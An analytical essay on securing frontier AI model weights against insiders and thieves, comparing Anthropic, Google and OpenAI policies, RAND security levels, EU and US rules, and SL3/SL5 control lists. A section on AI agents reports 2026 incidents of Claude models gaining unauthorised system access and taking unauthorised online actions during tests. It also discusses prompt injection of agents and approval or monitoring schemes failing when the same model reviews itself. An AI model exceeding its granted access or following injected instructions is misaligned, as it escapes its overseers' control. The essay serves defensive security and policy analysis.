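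Ding is hard to place among the four kinds. Prosecutors said that a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer within weeks of his first uploads, and that he later founded his own company in China. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. No public evidence shows that an intelligence service recruited or placed him. He looks like an employee who sought a backer, which puts his resources at OC3 even though a state stood to gain.

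Ding is not known to have taken any weights. A thousand documents are tiny beside a frontier model, and a terabyte of weights could not be copied by pasting it into a notes application. But the case shows that an insider could copy sensitive material for a year at a company with a large security staff. It also bears on the part of the premise about the means to reproduce a model, because he took that kind of material.

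### Contractors and Claude Mythos Preview

In the other case, contractors gained access to a model but not its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a code that lets software use a model). They worked at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable.

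The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it exposed Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

Anthropic could cut the contractors off because they never held the weights. The case still damages a deployment-specific argument, because for those two weeks some people could use the model without an important part of its safeguards. Better protection of the weights would not have prevented this. The company's own monitoring apparently hadn't caught the problem in time, since the company learned of it from outside.

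### How Anthropic's policy on insiders changed

Much can depend on how a security policy defines an insider. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the set of protections it adopted for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard must stop, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its change log.

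In the footnote, "sophisticated" describes any insider, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders are "basic" risks, and the standard had to address only these. It therefore covered a skilled hacker in the finance department who couldn't get access, but not a junior engineer who could request an hour on the relevant servers. Anthropic didn't state how many employees were in each group. Eight days after the revision took effect, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

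Anthropic justified the narrower standard with the argument described earlier, that a universal jailbreak is likelier than theft to put an unguarded model in many people's hands. This is a fair reason to worry less about a state that keeps its copy. It works badly for an employee with access, who could give many people the unguarded model with a single upload. The policy also leaves out state programmes on the grounds that tests should show they would gain little from the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to a disgruntled employee, who doesn't need to gain anything from the model to publish it.

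The practical defence of the exclusion is that people who run and repair the systems holding the weights need access to them, and controls strict enough to stop those people from stealing the weights are expensive and slow down research. Anthropic also promised to strengthen these protections as it prepared for higher security levels. These points explain why the standard was hard to meet, but they don't make a theft by such a person any less dangerous.

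Anthropic revised the policy again in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, effective 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest language on insiders is in the industry recommendations and applies only to models that can automate research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It expects this to require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive.

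That recommendation is broad enough to cover an employee who steals the weights, but the measures listed beneath it target insiders who get around the company's internal rules for using its models, and Anthropic mentions the risk of someone secretly modifying a model. A separate recommendation in the same row covers theft of the weights and suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Neither recommendation binds Anthropic. Its own plan for models that help people make known weapons is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the table that sets out the plan doesn't specify which insiders those protections must stop.

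Anthropic separates the columns on the grounds that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company isn't lowering any existing mitigation, although it dropped its commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the recommendation on insiders and its extension to the chief executive. He objects that if the industry column describes what it would take to keep people safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient.

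The objection is strongest when the attacker is an insider. A company can plausibly argue that it can't match a hostile state's spending, or that it would fall behind its competitors by trying. But requiring two people to approve access to the weights costs far less, and it protects the company's property whatever its competitors do.

### Interfaces that cannot copy the weights

RAND's main defense against insiders at SL3 is to let people work with the weights without being able to read them. Nevo and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

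1. The company provides a few approved functions. A researcher can send inputs and receive the model's answers, or the numbers needed for further training, but never the weights. These functions need careful design, because one that returns a single weight on request would let someone copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.
2. Researchers can run any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but the company limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
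3. Researchers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room where guards or checks stop anyone from bringing in or removing storage devices.

A limit on outgoing data can work against one insider but fail against several. RAND suggests, as an example, giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. The trillion-parameter model used earlier as a stand-in is 500 gigabytes when compressed, so one dishonest researcher would need nearly 42 years to take it all. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, and taking that much would need about ten years.

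Someone who controlled all 50 accounts, such as an outside hacker who had broken into the researchers' machines, could take the whole model in ten months and a quarter of it in about ten weeks. The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far above RAND's 1% ceiling, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1,000-gigabyte model. A developer therefore needs to cap the total as well as each person's quota.

RAND notes that much existing research software, including popular tools for debugging and for studying how models work inside, requires full access to the weights. A company that adopts these interfaces therefore has to rebuild those tools or move the work into the isolated room.

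### How many people, and how many approvals

Whether to cut access to the low tens of people is disputed. As a compromise, RAND sets a different limit at SL3 for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may use the interface with limited output, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights.

To estimate what these limits achieve, we can keep the invented assumption that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others.

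| People with access | Chance that at least one is willing | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |

If one person can take the weights alone, even 20 people are too many for an allowance of 0.5%. If every sensitive action needs a second person's approval, 100 people roughly fit within it. On these assumptions, requiring approval reduces the risk more than cutting the number of people with access, which supports the experts who thought it unnecessary to cut that number to the low tens. This holds only if there is no way around the approval rule, and RAND warns about forced code submissions and other routes to the same files.

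The calculation treats disloyalty as random, which is reasonable for an employee acting alone. But a state chooses whom to approach, and after recruiting one person it can try to recruit that person's approver, so the right-hand column understates the risk from states. Reducing the number of people with access doesn't fully solve this either, because a group of 20 is easier to vet and watch but also easier for a foreign service to identify and target. Against states, the developer needs both measures and further ones from SL4, such as a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that guards the weights takes effect, so that other people can see the change and block it.

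Anthropic described plans along these lines in October 2024. They included removing standing high-level access to the weights and granting temporary access only with a hardware security key, a stated justification and another employee's approval. The company also planned to plant fake weights as traps, which would catch an employee looking for weights to steal as well as an intruder.

### Vetting, monitoring and the people at the top

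At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees. It also calls for extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeating the screening matters because loyalties change. Ding had worked at Google for about three years when he started uploading files. At SL4, RAND wants a programme modelled on the one the US uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, preferably with help from counterintelligence agencies.

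Even strict vetting misses people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and an agent a state trains for the job will have a history designed to pass the checks. A safety case should therefore treat vetting as lowering the chance that an employee is disloyal, and rely on interfaces and approvals to limit what a disloyal employee can do.

Monitoring helps against insiders only where it covers their activity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment, notes that offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. The commentary calls the design thoughtful but warns that it depends heavily on assumptions about coverage. For a safety case, the unmonitored clusters matter more than average coverage, since a careful insider would choose them.

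Senior people are especially hard to guard against because they can change the rules. RAND scores two ways of working through an organisation's leadership, which are pressuring the company, for instance through an investor (1, 1, 1, 3, 5), and gaining access with the leaders' cooperation (1, 1, 2, 3, 5). Both are mostly tools of states. Requiring a second approval gives little protection if the approver fears being fired for refusing. The SL4 benchmark addresses this with instructions for staff on how to report suspicious access outside the company, for example to the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

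### Whether AI agents count as insiders

Developers now give AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) many of the permissions engineers have. Agents write code, run experiments and launch jobs on the clusters where weights are stored. Anthropic already treats them as insiders in its plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble, including "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

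Incidents in 2026 show that this matters in practice. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that the company reported on 30 July. A misconfigured third-party test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's own tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

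In all these cases the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the models were doing hacking exercises. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent doing ordinary work would try to copy its developer's weights. They are better evidence about containment, because in the July cases the models had access that the testers didn't know about. An employee's permissions can be wrong in the same way, but an agent may try thousands of actions in the time an employee tries one.

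There is a reasonable case against calling agents insiders. They are software, the developer can record everything they do and shut them down, and nobody can bribe them or threaten their families. On this view, ordinary software rules, such as giving each program only the access it needs, are enough, and the term "insider" adds a speculative question about agents' goals.

An outsider can use an agent that has no aims of its own, so the developer doesn't have to settle that question. The outsider hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the agent may follow them. In RAND's table, even amateurs score 2 on the nearest row, prompt-triggered code execution, but they score 1 on bribing a person. Attackers who could never recruit one of a company's engineers may therefore be able to take over its agent.

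Agents also break two assumptions that hold for human insiders. The first is that an insider has much less expertise than a professional hacking team. An agent built on a leading hacking model has an insider's access and, by the earlier planning judgement about a syndicate with such a model, close to an OC4 operation's skill with software. The same is true of an employee who can use that model without its public safeguards. Anthropic notes that internal tools are less restricted than its products.

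The other assumption is that two approvers are unlikely to fail together. If one agent proposes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, whatever misled the first may mislead the second. The approval then adds little, and the middle column of the table above is a better guide than the right-hand one. At least one approver for any action that could move the weights should be a human who reads the request. Using AI to search the logs has a similar weakness if the same model wrote them.

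Agents should therefore be on the list of excluded attackers whenever their accounts have a route to the weights. The developer should plan for SL4 measures on that route, even if SL3 is enough against the people on the list.

### Naming insiders in the argument

A safety case shouldn't rely on "SL3" to cover insiders. For each kind of insider, the developer should state what access they have, how many there are, who might be backing them, and which measure stops them. The developer should address lone employees, employees working for criminals, employees working for a state, contractors and vendors, and AI agents separately, and state whether senior executives are included.

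For the model that coaches beginners, one entry might be the claim that no single employee can copy the weights, whoever is paying or threatening them, because every route requires a second person's approval and the total data leaving is capped. The evidence would be a test in which a skilled team started with a real engineer's account and failed to copy the weights. Another entry might be that a state could succeed by recruiting both an engineer and an approver, with an estimate of the chance of that during the exposure window.

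If the developer can't rule out theft by insiders, the risk calculation still includes them as a class of thief. If an employee would publish the weights, the chance of catastrophe is as high as it would be if every beginner had the model, even if the employee could do little with it alone.

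## What developers and regulators require for each capability

Several developers have published rules that tie the protection of a model's weights to its capabilities, and the most detailed come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three start from capability thresholds, as a safety case would, but they state the security requirement differently. Google names a level on RAND's scale. Anthropic mostly names the people who must not gain from a theft, and adds a RAND level for two capabilities. OpenAI lists security practices without naming a RAND level or ranking attackers.

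The entries also differ in how binding they are. Google recommends its levels to the whole frontier AI field, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the industry, and OpenAI sets requirements for itself. The table follows version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

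| Capability | Google recommends | Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic recommends to the industry | OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known weapons | SL2+ | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Its list of controls for High models |
| Helping expert teams make novel weapons | No separate threshold | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 | No further development until it has specified a Critical standard |
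| Large-scale cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | The High list, then the same halt at Critical |
| Speeding up AI research | SL3 | Same as the next row, if the pace of progress doubles | Roughly SL4, if the pace of progress doubles | The High list |
| Fully automating AI research | SL4 | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 | The same halt at Critical |
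| Large-scale manipulation | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold | Left to other policies |

### What Google means by SL2+

Google introduced SL2+, which is not one of RAND's levels, in April 2026. It defines SL2+ as SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers who don't work for a state. Examples of these measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, 24-hour incident response, and test attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups.

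Those attackers are almost exactly the ones RAND puts in OC3, and RAND calls a system that will likely thwart them SL3. Google's goal is therefore higher than the label suggests, but Google says only that the extra measures "address risks" from these attackers, not that the attackers will probably fail.

Google says in a footnote that its SL3 may add measures to prevent unilateral access (access by one person acting alone) and to stop data from leaving, so SL2+ may lack them. These controls are the most effective against a dishonest engineer. Without them, a model at SL2+ could have a whole team looking for disloyal staff while one engineer could still copy the weights.

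Google also adopts only the goals of RAND's levels, not the benchmarks that list security measures. This is a reasonable reading of RAND, which warned against treating the lists as a standard. But it means outsiders can't check the claim against a list, so the developer needs to show by testing that the attackers fail.

A model can pass Google's process without reaching the recommended security level. Google may judge its security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

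The comparison with other developers makes sense when the other model is already free to download, because a thief would gain nothing. It is much weaker when the other model is closed but badly guarded, since nobody outside that company has the capability yet. Suppose a rival's weights have a 10% chance of being stolen and Google's have a 2% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 12%. If Google relaxes its security to match the rival's, that chance rises to 19%. If every developer measures itself against the others, none has to reach the recommended level.

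### OpenAI's list, and its rule about halting

OpenAI applies one list of security practices to any model it rates High, whether the danger is weapons, hacking or AI research. The list includes overlapping layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, checks on suppliers, continuous monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI says that its practices align with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and protect against external and internal adversaries, but it does not say how capable those adversaries might be.

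OpenAI's commitments are to security measures. The list is in an appendix that OpenAI describes as illustrative, although the passage on security says the company "will require" the practices. Either way, the same controls apply to a model that coaches beginners and a model that gives every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. The thieves who could do harm with those two models have little in common, so anyone writing a safety case for either model would have to work out a separate list of attackers.

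The timing of the requirement suits the problem better, because the weights are exposed as soon as the developer stores them. OpenAI requires security controls while it is developing a High model, but most other safeguards only before release. For AI research, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires at High.

At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule is stricter than anything in Google's or Anthropic's documents. Astra was the first model to trigger it, in September 2026.

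*OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes some of the precautions OpenAI took with Astra. OpenAI made the model harder to use for harmful hacking requests, planned to release it first to a limited group, and said it would monitor the model for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. These measures help only while Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, so a safety case for Astra would also need to cover the security half of the Critical standard, including which attackers that security must stop.

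### Why Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations

GovAI recounts that in its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with two columns, one for what Anthropic calls its plan as a company and one for its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations".

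Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem, in which each company would be better off if all took precautions but loses by acting alone. Its old policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that a careful company that stopped development alone would let careless ones set the pace and lose its own ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

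Google makes a milder version of the same point, saying that its security recommendations are effective only if the entire field applies them and "of limited social utility if not".

For weight security, the argument is partly right. If two companies have equally dangerous models and one has poor security, a determined thief will take the poorly guarded model, and the other company's spending achieves much less. This is a reason why a company might accept a risk, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. A deployment-specific argument assumes that certain attackers will not get this developer's weights, and a competitor's weak security doesn't make that true. A developer that goes ahead because others would anyway is making a different argument, about how much it adds to an existing danger.

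Anthropic keeps the two arguments separate in its reporting rules. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it contributes little to the total risk. If the comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends to the industry varies by capability. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 but does not say it expects to meet that itself. It plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, and it will suggest to governments how to detect novel-weapons threats early.

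That is a large gap. ASL-3 left out state programmes because they would gain little from a model that helps beginners, but a model that replaces a rare specialist could help a modest state programme a great deal. The reason for leaving states out therefore no longer applies at the threshold where Anthropic plans to keep using ASL-3.

Anthropic makes some firmer promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed them, delaying development if necessary. If a competitor has much better protections that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it promises a significant effort to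 adopt them, but doesn't promise to delay anything.

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Neither promise therefore covers a model whose only dangerous ability is to help with weapons. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies.

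The remaining binding commitments are mostly about reporting. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months that describes the protections it has in place, and will either keep to that description or report how it has departed from it. Its security goals are in a separate public roadmap, and it describes them as targets to grade itself against, not hard commitments. A safety case can cite a risk report as evidence of what protections exist, but the policy gives no assurance that they will reach any particular level.

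### Known and novel weapons

The companies nearly agree on how to secure models that can help beginners. Google chooses SL2+, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, and OpenAI applies its general list of security measures. None of them asks for security against states, probably because, as Google says, the people who would gain most from such a model are poor at stealing.

That reason covers only thieves who use the weights themselves. Google knows that a leak could be "highly damaging", and the extra measures in SL2+ should help against a criminal gang or an employee who wants to publish the model. They offer little assurance against a state that steals the weights and later loses them. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the risk from that route alone used up the whole allowance for theft.

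Anthropic's recommendation covers the case where a thief passes the weights on to others. It asks developers for a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. It doesn't matter who the thief is, so a developer would fail this requirement if a state stole the weights and its copy reached a small extremist group. Anthropic's example of a suitable measure is central control over outside applications and software updates. This would stop an opportunist but probably not an intelligence service, so a developer could adopt it and still be unable to make the argument.

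The companies differ on novel weapons. Google defines its only critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that help a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates.

Here, considering who gains from the capability supports Anthropic's position. Google's reason for SL2+ doesn't apply to a team that could pay for an OC3 operation and still fund a laboratory. A model that could replace a top specialist would presumably also help weaker groups, and so cross Google's threshold. Google would then recommend SL2+ for a model that a state programme had good reason to steal.

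Google also has a lower "tracked" level for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm with such weapons. It does not recommend a RAND security level for this tier.

### Cyberattacks

The companies differ most over hacking. Anthropic's table has no threshold for it, so the policy recommends no security level for a model whose particular danger is hacking. OpenAI has two thresholds, with a halt at the upper one. Google has one, at SL2+.

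Google accepts that states might want such a model, but it chose a lower security level because it expects defenders and society to adapt after a theft and thinks higher security would hinder innovation.

Relying on defenders to adapt works only if they move faster than a thief, who may need only days. A better argument for modest security might be that open-weight models soon catch up in hacking. Google doesn't make this argument in its rationale, and it would fail for a model that had just made a large jump in hacking ability.

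Google's single threshold also covers a wide range of models. It applies once a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale, so a model like Astra would get the same SL2+ as one that barely crossed the threshold. RAND's 2024 scores also become a poor guide to the gangs that SL2+ should stop once those gangs have strong models of their own. Google expects its measures for each level to "evolve substantially", which may address this.

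A company can fairly consider cost when deciding how much to spend on security or whether to build a model at all, but cost has no bearing on whether a syndicate can steal the weights. A developer that stops at SL2+ because SL4 is expensive should include the remaining chance of theft in its risk calculation and should not claim to have excluded state attackers.

### AI research

The companies' positions are closest on full automation of AI research. Google recommends SL4, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, and OpenAI would halt. They disagree about the stage before it. Google recommends SL3 for a model whose use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with its historical rate. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, even if people still do much of the work.

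The difference comes mostly from what each company thinks a thief would get. Google expects stolen weights to be less useful without the company's surrounding systems. Anthropic is trying to catch the point at which AI starts to improve AI, and it asks developers to consider any team of users, including teams backed by top-tier states.

If Google is right about the early stage, a thief would need to rebuild the tools around the model, which might take a state with good engineers several months. That delay matters only if the capability becomes freely available in the meantime. If the exposure window is long, the state would finish rebuilding the tools well before it closes, and Google's reason for stopping at SL3 would be much weaker.

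SL4 may also be too low for the attackers that Anthropic names. A state might use one of its few OC5 operations to target a model that could replace a leading company's research staff. Defending against such an operation requires SL5, which RAND thought unattainable in 2024. Both companies most likely recommended the highest level they thought a developer could attain.

Anthropic's own plan also suggests that known methods are not enough. For this capability, it commits the company to completing significant "moonshot" research projects that would explore unconventional ways to secure weights against the world's best-resourced attackers. Under the plan, the required security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so a treaty that bound rival states could lower the requirement. Google also attaches a condition to its SL4 recommendation,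 stressing that the field as a whole must adopt it.

A safety case needs enough security to stop every attacker its argument has to exclude, whether or not that level is attainable. If it has to exclude OC5 operations and no developer can stop them, the argument fails, and the developer needs another reason to think the model is safe.

### Developers that name attackers directly

Some other companies' frameworks are closer to the form a safety case needs but are less detailed. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats once a model poses a high risk in any area the company tracks. That is close to RAND's definition of SL3. For critical-risk models, Microsoft promised its strongest safeguards but said security practice still had to mature.

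In its August 2025 framework, xAI claims security sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The phrase does not specify the size of the operation, so it covers both a lone hobbyist and a syndicate that spends $10 million, which RAND would place in OC4.

Meta's February 2025 framework names no attackers. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised to stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and protect against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta could therefore meet its promise on theft with weak security if anything stronger were infeasible or commercially impracticable.

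In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included a lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of capability thresholds at which a company would pause.

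Several of SaferAI's criteria concern containment, which covers the security of the weights. SaferAI scores companies on whether each risk threshold has a matching containment threshold, whether the company has defined the measures precisely, whether it has shown that they are enough, and whether a third party has checked. The low totals measure what companies had written down, so a company with good security but a vague document would score badly.

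The scores also predate the current texts from Google and Anthropic, but the criteria are easy to apply to the new ones. Google does best on matching, because each of its critical thresholds has a security level. Anthropic has a matching security recommendation for three of its four thresholds. For the fourth, which covers AI systems that might sabotage their users' work, it calls for monitoring and restrictions on the AI instead. OpenAI has a list of security measures for High models and has committed to writing a standard for Critical ones. None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability of theft, so a reader can't tell whether the security would meet a limit as strict as the 0.5% used earlier.

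### The EU Code of Practice

According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply.

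The Code requires a company that signs it to set a "security goal" specifying the threat actors its security measures should stop, which is much like a list of excluded attackers. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities.

The third draft, of March 2025, went further and called for protection that met at least RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent. The final text specifies no RAND level. It keeps the types of attacker that SL3 covers, but drops the measure of their possible skill and money and the expectation that these attackers will probably fail. Two companies can therefore both name "non-state external threats" while one prepares for a lone hacker and the other for a syndicate with $1 million.

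The change has some merit, because a fixed level would have been too strict for some models and too lax for others. Basing the goal on a model's capabilities is closer to how a safety case should work. But this approach depends on the company being honest and careful about which attackers to expect, especially whether they include states.

Two other provisions fit the idea of an exposure window. The duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers retired models that the company still stores. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible, but it is safe only if the comparison includes the dangerous capability itself. A closed model might be weaker than an open one on general benchmarks and still be better at helping with a pathogen.

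OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is also its public summary for the Code. OpenAI describes encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve access, limiting how fast anyone can extract data through internal interfaces, and screening staff and contractors. It sorts models into three risk tiers for hacking and for weapons, but doesn't make the security measures stricter for higher tiers. It names insiders as a threat and doesn't specify any outside attackers, though the full version that the Code calls for may.

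### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers insiders, but it sets no level of security and doesn't require developers to say which outsiders they can stop. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

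The law requires developers to follow what they publish, so it can make a company's own security promises enforceable. It may also make developers cautious about what they promise, because a developer that writes "SL3" into its framework risks a penalty if it falls short. Breaches are hard to prove when a framework describes the security programme only in general terms.

The companies have left some of their strongest language out of the documents they use to comply with the law. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* for California law and says that the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond legal requirements. Only the *Preparedness Framework* includes the commitment to halt development at Critical. Anthropic complies with laws such as SB 53 through separate documents, so the table of plans and recommendations in its policy isn't its main legal commitment.

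The legal definition of harm is also much broader than the companies' own. OpenAI's legal framework covers a model's material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The choice between these definitions can change which thieves a developer has to keep out. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage. That is ten times the threshold in the legal definition but far below the one in OpenAI's other definition. A criminal gang that steals a hacking model could plausibly cause $1 billion in damage, so a safety case based on the legal definition has to rule out theft by such gangs, while one based on the higher threshold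 might not.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California, but weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign state had secretly stolen its weights would not have to report the theft under that provision if no one had been hurt, even though it had already made the premise of the developer's safety case false. Other developers and the public would then miss rare evidence of how often such thefts happen.

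New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required developers to describe protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", and to report theft of weights if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor before the act became final brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

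## Checking whether the required level is reached, and what to do if it is not

A developer that needs SL3 or SL4 for its argument also needs evidence that attackers at that level would fail. It can compare its systems with a list of controls, bring in outside auditors, pay skilled people to attempt a theft, or point to its record of incidents. The first is the easiest, and two new lists came out in 2026.

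### Control lists for SL3 and SL5

In August 2026, RAND published 262 controls for SL3. It adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for a company to phase in over six to 12 months.

RAND's list is meant to defend against organised crime and insiders, so completing it gives a company no assurance against a state. It also covers only the weights. RAND drew up separate security levels and identified 44 attack vectors for the know-how behind a model, which a safety case also has to cover.

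A developer also has to start on the list before it knows that it needs SL3. If it waits until its tests first reveal a dangerous capability, and a free equivalent appears four months later, it will finish two to eight months too late.

The list for SL5 comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, which ran nine months of workshops and research with about 100 security engineers, government specialists and data centre operators. They thank, among others, security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. They published a first draft in March 2026 and updated it in June. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

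Under the draft, the company does its development work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only systems that may handle the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building, runs only code that the company has tested and signed, and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Anything too big for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Staff vetting has five tiers. Only staff in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone.

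The SL5 draft has 43 controls in ten families, far fewer than the 262 RAND lists for a much lower level. The draft is shorter because Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and listed only what SL5 adds to existing standards. They say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. A company could therefore complete all 43 and still be far from SL5. The draft also has no measures specific to AI models stealing their own weights, though the defences against states overlap with those that threat would require.

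Some of the draft's requirements cannot yet be met. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and that commercial chip makers don't try to defend against physical attacks. They also don't know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If nobody can, companies may be unable to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. SL5 could therefore arrive after the capability it is meant to protect, even if everything goes to plan.

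### What a completed list leaves open

A list shows which controls a company has, but not whether they work. Suppose a company has a 99% chance of setting up each of RAND's 262 controls correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$0.99^{262} \approx 7\%$$

On average, two or three controls would be faulty. Most single faults wouldn't let a thief reach the weights, because another layer would still block access, but the company wouldn't know which controls had failed.

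Anthropic found a fault of this kind in its service. According to rud.is, from May 2025 until April 2026 all traffic from the vendors who supply people to rate its models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached reviewers. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The fault didn't involve the weights, but a weight-security control could fail the same way while a checklist still listed it as in place.

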